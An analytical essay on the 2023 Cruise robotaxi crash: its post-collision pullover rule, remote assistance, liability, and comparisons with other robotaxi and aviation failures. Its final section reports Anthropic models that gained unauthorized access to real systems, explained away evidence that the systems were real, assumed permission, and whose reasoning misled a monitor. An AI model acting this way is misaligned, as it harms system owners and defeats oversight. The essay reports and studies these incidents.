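A car's connection to remote human help may fail, sometimes for many cars at once. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes a large power outage in San Francisco that left many robotaxis stopped in busy streets. The effects of such an outage would be worse if every car had to wait for a human before doing anything unusual.

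This is a strong objection to depending on remote staff for ordinary driving, but a much weaker one for the few cars that have just hit something that could be a person. Keeping those cars still during an outage would block very few additional lanes. A car could also turn on its hazard lights and use its loudspeaker to ask people nearby to check underneath and call 911.

#### Blocked emergency vehicles

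Complaints about robotaxis blocking fire engines were part of the reason to clear the road quickly. The harm from such delays belongs in *B*. If one wait in 10,000 on the city street delayed an emergency crew badly enough to cause one more severe injury, *B* would be about 21 times as large, and the break-even value of *p* would rise from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 5,000. Even then, a car with a 1 in 20 chance of having a person underneath should stay put.

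If someone is under the car, the emergency crew is probably on its way to that spot. Otherwise, a remote worker can check the video and release the car within a minute or so. The street blockages that caused trouble for robotaxi companies in 2023 lasted much longer than that.

#### Human error

Remote workers also make mistakes. According to a federal investigation cited by Markey's office, a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but the software didn't reject it in that case.

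A worker could also miss a trapped person and let the car move. That possibility lowers *q* and would be a reason to give the worker a clear view of the car's sides and of the last seconds before the collision. It doesn't justify skipping the check, because a car that moves without one effectively has a *q* of zero.

### What robotaxi companies do in 2026

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they used remote staff. All seven refused to tell his office how often the staff step in. No federal standard covers this work. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the answers as a patchwork of safety practices.

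The published letters show that pulling over without human help is still a common fallback. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that if a remote specialist doesn't respond, its truck would perform a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that its cars can reach a minimal risk condition without any connection, for example by pulling over. Both fallbacks are sensible when the connection is lost in normal driving.

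Waymo's answer is the most relevant to the Cruise crash because it deals with collisions. Waymo told the senator that it designs collision alerts to reach remote staff in about 100 milliseconds so they can confirm that a collision occurred, but that its cars are "designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". By this account, a Waymo car can move after a crash without a human's approval, as the Cruise car did in San Francisco.

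Waymo's letter is a general description, and it doesn't establish that a Waymo car would drag someone in the same way. Waymo may well have an exception for pedestrians that it didn't mention, and it declined to provide its internal procedures for such situations, calling them confidential. Its software may also be much better than Cruise's at keeping track of people close to the car. But the letter leaves the main question open, and none of Aurora, Tesla or Zoox described a rule that holds a car still after a possible pedestrian collision until a person has checked it.

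Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, responds to collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. The team can also use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph from the lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training. This is close to what the car should do in the freeway example, which is to wait until a human has looked and then move slowly out of a dangerous place.

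Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph, which is faster than the Cruise car went while dragging the woman. Tesla says this is meant to move a car quickly out of a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to arrive. It describes checking the connection quality and the health of the car's systems before a takeover, but doesn't mention checking for people around or under the car.

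Putting a human in charge of the movement has its own risks. Walford (July 2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had told the federal regulator about a crash classified as a remote operator collision. One report isn't enough to tell whether remote driving is more dangerous than letting the software drive. But the decision about whether a car may move should be separate from the decision about who drives it, because a remote worker can keep a car still without driving it.

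### Keeping a driver in the car

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver sits in the car, watches the automated driving system and takes over if something goes wrong. Koopman thinks such a person could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before it hit the woman. The driver could also have called 911. Safety drivers could have moved cars that were stuck in traffic, which would have removed much of the pressure for automatic pullovers.

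The claim about the dragging is convincing, because a safety driver would have needed only to notice the impact and press the brake. Exponent cites research in which most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an easily identifiable hazard directly in front of them. Someone who reacted to the impact that quickly would have been braking before the car first stopped and could have kept it stopped. A slower driver might have let it roll some distance, but surely not the full 20 feet.

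A safety driver would have been less likely to prevent the first impact than the dragging. To prevent the impact, they would have had to see the danger while the woman was still standing in the next lane, and override a car that was driving through a green light much as other drivers would. People who supervise a machine for hours also tend to lose concentration when they rarely have to intervene. But even a bored safety driver would have felt the car go over something.

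The main objection is cost, because a taxi with a paid employee in the front seat saves nothing on labor. A company that had to keep one there forever would have little reason to build a driverless car. Koopman objects to the timing because there had already been many incidents with emergency crews, and he suspects that business and publicity interests drove the decision. He isn't asking for a permanent employee in the car.

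Cruise's mileage partly supports him. If the company had driven five million miles without a collision of this kind, it could have concluded with 95 percent confidence only that such collisions happened less than about once every 1.7 million miles. (A standard statistical rule sets the upper limit on the rate at three divided by the number of miles.) That is a much weaker assurance than the recall notice's figure of 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that these collisions happened less than once every 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without one.

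A company with a longer record has a better case for removing the driver. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, requiring a safety driver in every Waymo could well lead to more deaths by slowing the spread of a safer car. But an average over all crashes is little evidence of what a car does in the few seconds after it has hit someone. A company can also make its cars wait for a remote check in those seconds without putting drivers back in them.

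## Whether the fault lay in the aim, the rule or the knowledge

The simplest defense of the Cruise car is that it had a good aim and a false belief. Koopman summarizes Quinn Emanuel's account in much those terms: the car did something designed to enhance safety, and this went wrong because it had not detected the pedestrian underneath. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Cruise designed the pullover maneuver to reduce harm.
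2. Pulling over is the right response to a side impact.
3. The car's software recorded a side impact.
4. The harm therefore came from the false belief and not from the aim.

If the false belief was the whole problem, Cruise needed better tracking and could leave the rest of its design alone. The argument is mostly right about Cruise's aim, but it takes for granted the faulty rule that permitted the car to drive after recording a side impact.

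### What the pullover was for

Descriptions of the maneuver's purpose differ slightly. According to Exponent, Cruise designed it so that the car could reposition itself, if possible, to a minimal risk condition away from active traffic. In a written account of the crash, Cruise said the maneuver was meant to avoid "further road safety issues". Only the recall notice added "other disruption" to the things the car was supposed to minimize after a collision, so by Cruise's own description the maneuver also served to keep traffic moving.

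Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the immediate pullover because of complaints about blocked lanes. If so, this second purpose would carry more weight. Neither report confirms his suspicion, and he notes that Exponent's redacted analysis gives no reason for the design other than reaching a minimal risk condition.

Even if he is right, a second purpose doesn't make the aim bad. California expects human drivers to have the same mixture of purposes. Its *Vehicle Code section 20002* requires a driver whose crash has damaged only property to stop at the closest spot that "will not impede traffic" or put other drivers in danger. Keeping the road clear also helps protect people, since ambulances use the same lanes.

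The rest of Cruise's collision rule is better evidence of its priorities than any statement of purpose. After a frontal collision with a vulnerable road user, Cruise had the car make an emergency stop and stay put. A stopped car blocks the lane just as much after a frontal collision as after a side collision, so if Cruise had cared only about clear lanes, it would have programmed the car to pull over in both cases. Cruise put an injured person ahead of traffic, at least where it expected the person to be in front of the car.

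That supports the first premise, though it doesn't show that the designers gave no weight to disruption. They presumably thought a person struck in a side impact was in less danger from further movement, so a fairly weak preference for clear lanes could have been enough to favor moving the car. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether it was.

### Pulling over after a side impact

The second premise sounds obvious if one pictures two cars scraping doors. It is much less obvious when the car has hit a person.

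California's rules for human drivers depend on whether anyone is hurt. *Vehicle Code section 20001*, under which the police cited the Nissan's driver, requires a driver in a crash that injures another person to "immediately stop the vehicle at the scene of the accident". The instruction to find a spot out of traffic appears only in the section on property damage. Neither section mentions which side of the vehicle was hit.

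Cruise's rule began with a similar distinction, separating motor vehicles and other large objects from vulnerable road users. But the software then used the location of the impact to decide whether a car that might have hit a person should stay where it was. A human driver who hits a pedestrian gets no such exemption based on which part of the car made contact.

This comparison is limited because Section 20001 exists largely to stop drivers from fleeing, and a driver who rolls a few yards to the curb after hitting someone could well still be "at the scene". But if legislators had wanted drivers to clear the lane after injuring someone, they could have written that into the law, as they did for crashes that damage only property.

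The premise is also doubtful on physical grounds. Someone hit by the side of a moving car may end up lying against it, like the cyclist in the earlier example. When a car turns, its rear wheels take a tighter path than its front wheels, by roughly a foot or more for a car the length of a Chevrolet Bolt in a tight right turn. A person lying against the car's right side, just clear of the front wheel, could therefore be in the path of the rear one. If the car is pulling over to the right, the rule endangers that person even when the software has correctly recorded a side impact.

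A defender of Cruise could answer that such cases are uncommon, since most people struck by the side of a car probably end up where the planning system can still steer around them. That is plausible, and most pullovers after a side impact may therefore hurt nobody.

But that is a low standard for a car that has just hit what may be a person. On a slow city street, where waiting does little harm, even a small chance that someone is underneath makes moving the worse choice. Koopman calls it "a problematic strategy" to have the car move after any impact, side or frontal, that potentially involved a pedestrian.

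### What the software had recorded

The third premise is the hardest to dispute, because Exponent reached that conclusion from the car's data and Cruise wrote in the recall notice that its system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". But the argument leaves out a second error, the mislabeled lane edge, without which the car would probably have stayed where it was.

It also leaves out that the software correctly presumed the car might have hit a person. The software recorded a side impact with something it treated as a vulnerable road user. The location was wrong, but the possibility of having hit a person was by itself a good reason to stay still. A human driver who knew she had hit somebody, but not which part of the car had done it, would have known enough to stop and look.

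The car had a true belief that favored staying and a false one that favored moving, and Cruise's rule made it act on the false one. So it isn't quite accurate to say that the car moved because it lacked the necessary knowledge.

The presumption arguably wasn't knowledge. The software applied it to every small or unidentified object, and would have applied it to a traffic cone, so it was much weaker evidence than an actual detection of a pedestrian. But such a default is meant to make the car behave carefully when the software hasn't identified what the car hit. Assuming that the object might be a person serves little purpose if the car may then drive off without checking.

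### Can the belief take all the blame?

The argument's last step is that because the false belief was necessary for the harm, the harm came from that belief and not from the aim. The premise is well supported, since the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had recorded a frontal impact. But the argument includes only the belief and the aim as possible causes, and the rule was necessary too. If Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after any collision with a possible pedestrian, the same false record would have caused no harm.

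People chose the rule that the software followed. Koopman says "someone had made a decision" that moving the car after a side impact was acceptable. That person, or more likely a group, allowed the car to move on the basis of one uncertain estimate.

The best defense of Cruise is that any machine that acts must rely on estimates. A car uses an estimate of where a pedestrian is whether or not it brakes. If the designers are to blame whenever a wrong estimate leads to harm, then every such crash is a design fault, and we can no longer distinguish a bad rule from bad information.

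This is correct about most of driving. A moving car can't suspend judgment about the road ahead, because continuing at the same speed is also a choice and may be fatal. But after its first stop, the taxi was standing still on a slow street, and waiting for better information would have done very little harm.

Cruise's designers also knew how to write a rule that allows for uncertainty. They had allowed for uncertainty about what the car had struck but not, as far as the published description shows, about where the struck object was.

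The software was also likely to estimate location poorly in this sort of collision. At the moment of contact, whatever the car hits is in or right next to the area that the bodywork hides from the lidar. Enough of another car or a standing adult probably stays in view for a decent estimate, but very little of a person lying on the road does. A designer who knew where the sensors were could have predicted that the software would sometimes misjudge the position of a person on the ground, though nobody could have predicted the raised leg.

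The false belief explains why the car moved on this occasion and not after some earlier collision, but that doesn't mean the rest of the design was sound. The rule seems to have been safe only when an unreliable estimate happened to be right, which makes it a bad rule.

### Trying to do the right thing and succeeding

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, separates an AI's motives from its knowledge and ability, a distinction that seems to fit this case well. He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is "trying to do" what the operator wants. An aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to notice that an action has a terrible side effect. Teaching it more about the world would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

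Christiano gives the example of an assistant who thinks the operator likes apples and buys some, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned behavior, because the assistant is trying to do what the operator wants and is merely wrong about what that is.

On this view, the Cruise car looks like an aligned system that made a mistake. Cruise wanted it to reduce harm, and it carried out a maneuver meant to do that, but it had the facts wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related distinction by listing mistakes and misalignment as separate areas of risk. The paper is about AI far more capable than a robotaxi, and it explicitly excludes a self-driving car crash from the severe harms it covers. It also warns that its areas of risk overlap and that many real cases will involve more than one.

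Christiano's distinction is an imperfect fit for the car, because it is doubtful that the car was trying to do what Cruise wanted. The assistant in the example has a general goal of pleasing the operator and infers that this means buying apples. If it learned that the operator preferred oranges, it would change its plan. As far as the published description shows, the car had no such general goal, only an instruction to stop in the outermost lane after certain collisions. A clear view of the woman's legs would not have changed what it did unless some other instruction mentioned legs, because nothing in the software connected the pullover to Cruise's reason for wanting it.

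Christiano anticipates this sort of difficulty. He writes that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low capabilities, and that the question may have no meaning for an assistant that can't even recognize its operator. He also admits that it's unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to AI systems in general. He thinks it's a mistake to say that a system wants whatever its makers optimized it for, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness without making that their motive. It would be a similar mistake to attribute to the car the purpose Cruise stated in the recall notice.

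The intention at issue is therefore that of the people who wrote the rule, who were probably trying to reduce harm. The car followed their rule, given what its software had recorded. If the dragging was a failure of competence and not of motive, part of that failure was in the rule itself.

The component that chose the car's response worked as intended, since it received a record of a side impact and selected the maneuver Cruise had prescribed for one. But the car as a whole, including its tracking software, did something Cruise did not want. Whether "the system" did what its makers intended therefore depends on how much of the car one includes. It makes sense to include all of it, because Cruise sent the whole car out to drive among pedestrians.

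Christiano's description of a good assistant is more useful here than the label "aligned". He expects such an assistant to decide whether to ask before acting by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it is in its own guess, and how annoying the question would be. The Cruise car asked for guidance and then moved without waiting for an answer. Someone weighing those considerations would have waited, because a person's life might depend on the decision, the car's estimate of where the impact occurred was poor, and answering such questions was the remote staff's job. Cruise's published rule left out this judgment about whether to wait. Christiano allows that an aligned AI can also get this judgment wrong, so the failure to wait doesn't settle whether the car was aligned.

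*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats this kind of judgment as a design decision. One of its examples of a safer design pattern is training a system to check in with the user before "any important and irreversible actions". It also proposes using a system's uncertainty to decide when to send a case to a more capable monitor. A developer has to build in either of these beforehand, so the question of fault leads back to the designers.

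### Reasonable and careless mistakes

Courts have long dealt with well-meaning people who had their facts wrong. Suppose two drivers back out of their driveways, each believing the way is clear, and each hits a child. One had walked around the car and checked the mirrors before the child ran out, while the other never looked. Both had the same harmless aim and false belief, but only the driver who didn't look was negligent.

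Lawyers call this kind of error a mistake of fact. An honest but careless mistake can sometimes defeat a criminal charge that requires intent, but it is no defense to a negligence claim, which depends on what a reasonable person would have believed and done. An argument from a good aim and a sincere but false belief is therefore incomplete unless it also shows that the belief was reasonable to act on.

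A car can't be reasonable or careless, so the question of fault has to be about people. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, and that the law should instead hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards such as reasonable care. Their examples are about defamation and copyright, but they mean the approach to cover AI generally.

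They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. This principle is awkward for Cruise because Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. If the public can expect this of a driver, a company that removes the driver should have to provide it by other means.

Ayres and Balkin also compare a harmful AI program to a defectively designed product, for which courts use a risk-utility test. Roughly, the test weighs the danger of a design against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Cruise had an inexpensive alternative, which was to keep the car still until one of the remote staff had looked at the video.

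Some scholars are more willing to treat an AI's actions as intentional. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for determining when the law should do so for a specific purpose, without treating the AI as a person. They draw on experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. Cruise's pullover would be a poor candidate because the car formed no strategy and applied a response that engineers had chosen in advance. The proposal could matter much more for a system that devises its own way of clearing the road.

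Cruise's designers must have believed, at least implicitly, that the software's estimate of where an impact occurred was reliable enough to let the car move after hitting a possible pedestrian. Was that a reasonable mistake?

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on how US negligence law should treat autonomous AI agents, argues that responsibility ends up in the wrong place if developers are excused because they could not have foreseen the specific causal pathway to a harm, however novel, complex or obscure it was. Cruise's defenders can offer that excuse, since no engineer would have predicted this exact sequence: another car threw the woman into the taxi's lane, the lidar could detect little of her except one leg, and someone had mislabeled the edge of the lane.

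That argument is persuasive here even if one doesn't accept it as a general principle, because Cruise had foreseen the relevant danger. The company made its cars stay put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, which is hard to explain unless somebody there had realized that driving on could injure a person in front of the car or under it. Even without imagining the Nissan, the designers could have asked what would happen if the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, which is an ordinary question about any estimate that controls a two-ton machine.

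It is harder to say whether anyone was negligent. That depends on what the engineers knew, how often the software had misjudged the location of impacts in testing, and what they did about it. Koopman notes that the public doesn't know whether Cruise had tracked the risk and accepted it, or had never tracked it. Misjudging a danger after weighing it is a different kind of mistake from never considering it. The redacted material may also contain a respectable justification.

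It is also unclear who approved the rule. Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors, which is Cruise's parent company and also a client of the law firm. The evidence is enough to call the rule unsound, but not to identify the people who should have known better.

### What the recall repaired

Cruise's recall notice can be read as blaming either the car's knowledge or its rule. Cruise attributes the October 2 pullover to the car wrongly recording the collision as a side impact. But it defines the defect more generally, as software that may pull the car over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", and doesn't explain when a pullover is desired. That definition covers a pullover based on a false record as well as one based on a correct record and a bad rule.

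The federal regulator's summary is closer to a criticism of the rule. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), a letter acknowledging the recall, describes the problem as software that may improperly cause the car to move to the side of the road after a crash. NHTSA warns that additional movement "can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash", although the maneuver was supposed to prevent a second crash. The letter doesn't mention the location of the impact, but that omission is weak evidence for this reading, because the letter is a form with only a few lines of description, which NHTSA asked Cruise to check against its own records.

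The remedy is no clearer, because Cruise describes it only as an update to the collision detection system, which it says was responsible for "detecting the collision and electing a post-collision response". The same software had therefore produced the false record and applied the rule to it. The update could have changed how the software detects collisions, how it chooses a response, or both. Cruise's statement that the updated car would have remained stationary fits all three possibilities. The notice doesn't mention the mislabeled lane edge.

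Cruise finished reviewing its driving data on October 23 and had installed the update on its supervised test cars by November 2. Changing which collisions lead to a pullover is usually much quicker than teaching software to locate a person lying against the bumper, so the short gap is weak evidence that the update changed the rule. But Cruise had been investigating since the night of the crash and may have started work on the update well before the review ended.

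A simple experiment would have shown which of the two repairs Cruise had made. Engineers could have driven an updated car past a pedestrian dummy so that the dummy struck its side and the software correctly recorded a side impact. The car would have stayed where it was if Cruise had changed the rule, and pulled over if Cruise had only improved the car's information about collisions. In the second case, a pedestrian hit by the side of the car would have been in as much danger as before. Cruise described no such test in its notice, and NHTSA didn't ask for one in its letter.

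## Comparable failures in other automated systems

Nineteen months after the Cruise crash, another empty robotaxi in San Francisco started to move with a person lying next to it. The car belonged to Amazon's Zoox and did not touch the person. This case and several others help show how unusual the Cruise crash was. The comparison covers what each action was for, what the system had wrong, what evidence contradicted it, how far the system could go, and who could have stopped it.

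### The scooter rider beside a Zoox car

On May 8, 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a Zoox car and fell beside it. Zoox reported in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), that its software could lose track of a vulnerable road user lying at certain spots right next to a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1 mph). The car could then drive off as though nobody were there. All 270 vehicles in the recall had the defect. Zoox paused its driverless operations and had new software on the cars by May 21.

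Accounts of the movement differ slightly. In the filing, Zoox says the car was stopped when the scooter hit it. In one Reuters report, Singh wrote that the car "continued turning and then stopped". In another, Shepardson and Singh wrote that it began to move and then stopped. The car may have paused partway through a turn, which would fit all three accounts. Nobody has published what made it stop, so it could have detected the rider again or stopped for an unrelated reason.

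The Zoox car was continuing its trip normally, whereas the Cruise car was pulling over because of a false record of a collision. In both cases, the software had no track of the person and treated ground with no tracked person on it as clear. That combination is dangerous whatever the car's reason for moving. Even if a company removed every automatic pullover from its software, the problem would remain each time a car set off from a stop.

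Zoox argued that the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff "for closer review". The Cruise car had also alerted remote staff, but it moved without waiting for them to respond. An alert protects someone on the ground only if the car stays still until a person responds, and Zoox did not say that its cars do. The rider on May 8 had collided with the car, so the impact system should have been relevant. The collision may have been too gentle for the system to detect, or the system may have detected it and the car moved anyway.

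According to Shepardson and Singh, the update improves how the cars track nearby pedestrians and keeps the cars from moving when someone is close. If so, Zoox may have changed its rule for moving as well as its tracking, but that rule would still depend on the software detecting people nearby.

### Robotaxis that moved and robotaxis that stayed

The Waymo car that killed the shop cat KitKat in October 2025 was also driving normally, leaving after a stop to pick up passengers. SFist's *Newly Released Video Shows Moment Bodega Cat Was Killed on 16th Street* (2025) identifies the woman who had crouched in front of the car as Meg Brigman. According to a *New York Times* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a Waymo spokeswoman's description of the car's video matched the shop's footage. The car's cameras therefore probably recorded Brigman crouching, which was indirect evidence that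 something was under the car.

Brigman was in the best position to stop the car but had no obvious way to do it. A witness quoted in the same article wants Waymo to add sensors under its cars and a way for people outside to communicate with the cars. An external button or microphone would have been useful during the 25 seconds the cat spent under the car, but it would not have helped the woman in San Francisco in 2023, because the Cruise car stood still too briefly for anyone to use it.

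In Zhuzhou, a city in central China, a robotaxi run by the bike-sharing company Hello hit two pedestrians on December 6, 2025, and trapped one of them underneath. Zhou and Lin, in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, describe footage of the car standing at a crosswalk while police and bystanders lifted it to free the person. Staying still was right, but it is unclear whether the software kept the car stopped. Yicai's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* reported five days after the crash that the authorities had not yet released an accident report.

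A week before that crash, according to Zhou and Lin, a passenger reported that her Hello robotaxi had hit another vehicle and then driven about 200 meters on to her destination. Customer service told her that a safety operator had intervened, though she had noticed no sign of it. If her account is right, the car did not pull over after the collision.

The best documented example of a robotaxi waiting after a collision comes from Santa Monica, California. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles near a school. Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle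 Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb.

That is close to what Koopman wanted from Cruise, though waiting on this street had little downside. The case was also easy because the child was on her feet and had left the road. The impact was near the right headlight, and no one outside Waymo knows whether the car would have waited if its software had recorded a side impact. Given what Waymo told Senator Markey about pulling over without human confirmation, either the company makes an exception for pedestrians or something else kept this car in place. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash and said it would cover Waymo's post-impact response.

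The Dallas crash of August 7, 2026, most resembles Cruise's. A man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when an SUV traveling at about 35 mph hit him from behind and threw him into an oncoming Waymo. He died at a hospital. According to Waymo's account, as relayed by the electric vehicle news site EVwire, its car was traveling at about 24 mph when it detected him about 150 feet ahead, on the far side of the road, and it slowed in case he crossed into its lane. The Cruise car, by contrast, had sped up while a pedestrian stood in the next lane.

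At 24 mph a car takes a little over four seconds to cover 150 feet, enough time to slow down considerably, though EVwire's figures do not include the speed at impact. The Waymo software only had to allow for the possibility that he would keep walking, not predict that the SUV would throw him. Police said the Waymo stopped afterward, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, but the published accounts do not establish where he lay in relation to the car, so it is hard to judge how much it mattered that the car stayed still.

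A handful of news stories is not enough to estimate how often such failures happen. Axios cites Waymo research covering more than 220 million driverless miles, which found 93 percent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than among human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities. Both figures are compatible with poor performance in the rare cases when someone is on the ground beside a car.

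### Boeing's MCAS

Aviation accidents are useful comparisons because official investigators have studied them in far more depth than outsiders have been able to study any robotaxi.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the plane's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. If the angle is too steep, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. Arkansas Online (2019) describes MCAS as intended to prevent stalling. Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about flight safety, explains that larger engines had made the plane unstable in some rare conditions, and that MCAS let Boeing counter this without a new type certificate or extra pilot training. Like Cruise's pullover, MCAS had a safety purpose and was also convenient for the company.

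On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor. Indonesia's investigators found that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, so it reacted as though the plane were close to a stall when it was climbing normally. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). On March 10, 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

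The 737 MAX carried a second angle-of-attack sensor, but MCAS did not compare the two sensors' readings. The contradicting evidence was much plainer than in the Cruise case, where the software would have had to combine several weak signals.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing assumed they would respond quickly, following federal guidance that pilots would react to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air crew took longer, and that Boeing's assessment had not considered repeated false activations. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the Indonesian investigators also faulted the crew's performance, the maintenance that had missed the bad sensor, and Boeing's poor documentation for pilots.

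Albright worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better pilot training. Better training might well have saved the Lion Air flight, but Boeing relied on the crew to guard against a false reading without properly explaining the system to them. Cruise's remote staff were in a similar position on October 2, since they could advise the car but connected only after it had started moving.

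After the Indonesian report came out, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It would turn on only if both sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to override it with the control column. Comparing the sensors makes a false belief less likely. The single activation and the override limit the damage if the belief is false anyway, even when both sensors are wrong in the same way. Cruise's software also had a limit, because it could search for a stopping place for only up to 100 feet, but that distance was too long to protect someone under the car.

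### Qantas Flight 72

Unlike MCAS, the Airbus A330 compared several sources before it acted, but it still went wrong once. Comparing sources is therefore not enough on its own to prevent this kind of failure.

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly pitched down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the pitch-down to one of three units that supplied flight data to the plane's control computers. The unit had started to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor had combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. The other two units kept working correctly.

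To filter out false angle-of-attack readings, the computers compared the readings from three units. When one strayed too far from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the current readings. A single spike had passed by then and did no harm. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers used it as a valid reading. That happened on Flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

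The movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds and that a milder one followed nearly three minutes later. No pilot could have reacted quickly enough to prevent the first one. Seat belts made the biggest difference to who got hurt, and at least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened.

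The ATSB judged the method for processing the readings "generally very effective". Flight 72 was the only known case of this flaw pitching a plane down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles before the dragging, or around half a million hours if they averaged 10 mph. The comparison is rough because each case involves only one event. Still, Airbus could say much more plausibly than Cruise that ordinary experience would not have revealed the problem, and it redesigned the method anyway.

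The computers on Flight 72 also acted on the false reading for less time than the systems in the other cases. The bad sensor on the Lion Air plane kept giving false readings, so MCAS kept activating. The Cruise software never revisited its classification of the collision as a side impact.

### Language models told they were in a simulation

In all the cases so far, it seems fair to blame wrong or missing information for what the system did. Recent incidents involving language models are harder to explain that way.

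*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Unlike the Cruise robotaxi, the models were trying to complete an exercise, not carry out a safety maneuver. They also had evidence that the systems were real, which they tended to disregard or explain away.

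In July, Anthropic published a first explanation that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, which resembled the simple defense of the Cruise car. In September, the company withdrew that claim and wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they said they believed.

Its researchers tested the explanation by rerunning one model from points partway through its task with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model seems to have interpreted the evidence in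 whatever way let it continue.

The Cruise car's record of a side impact counted as a false belief because the car would have acted differently if the record had been different. The model's stated belief mostly fails that test, because weakening the belief changed the model's behavior little.

Some of the other models behaved differently. One stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so its mistake about permission probably influenced its behavior.

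Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left far more time to intervene than in San Francisco. Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious one, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. The wheel monitor that stopped the Cruise car didn't have this weakness, because it worked independently of the software's mistaken records. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch these behaviors reliably.

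Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its findings about their internal states are tentative. It has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Purpose of the action | Would correct information have prevented it? | What limited the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Leave the traffic lane after a collision | Yes | A supposed wheel fault, by luck |
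| Zoox, 2025 | Continue a trip | Probably | Unknown |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Prevent a stall | Yes | Only the pilots, who did not manage to stop it |
| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | Prevent a stall | Yes | The false readings were brief |
| Claude models, 2026 | Complete an exercise | Not reliably | Unambiguous evidence in some runs |

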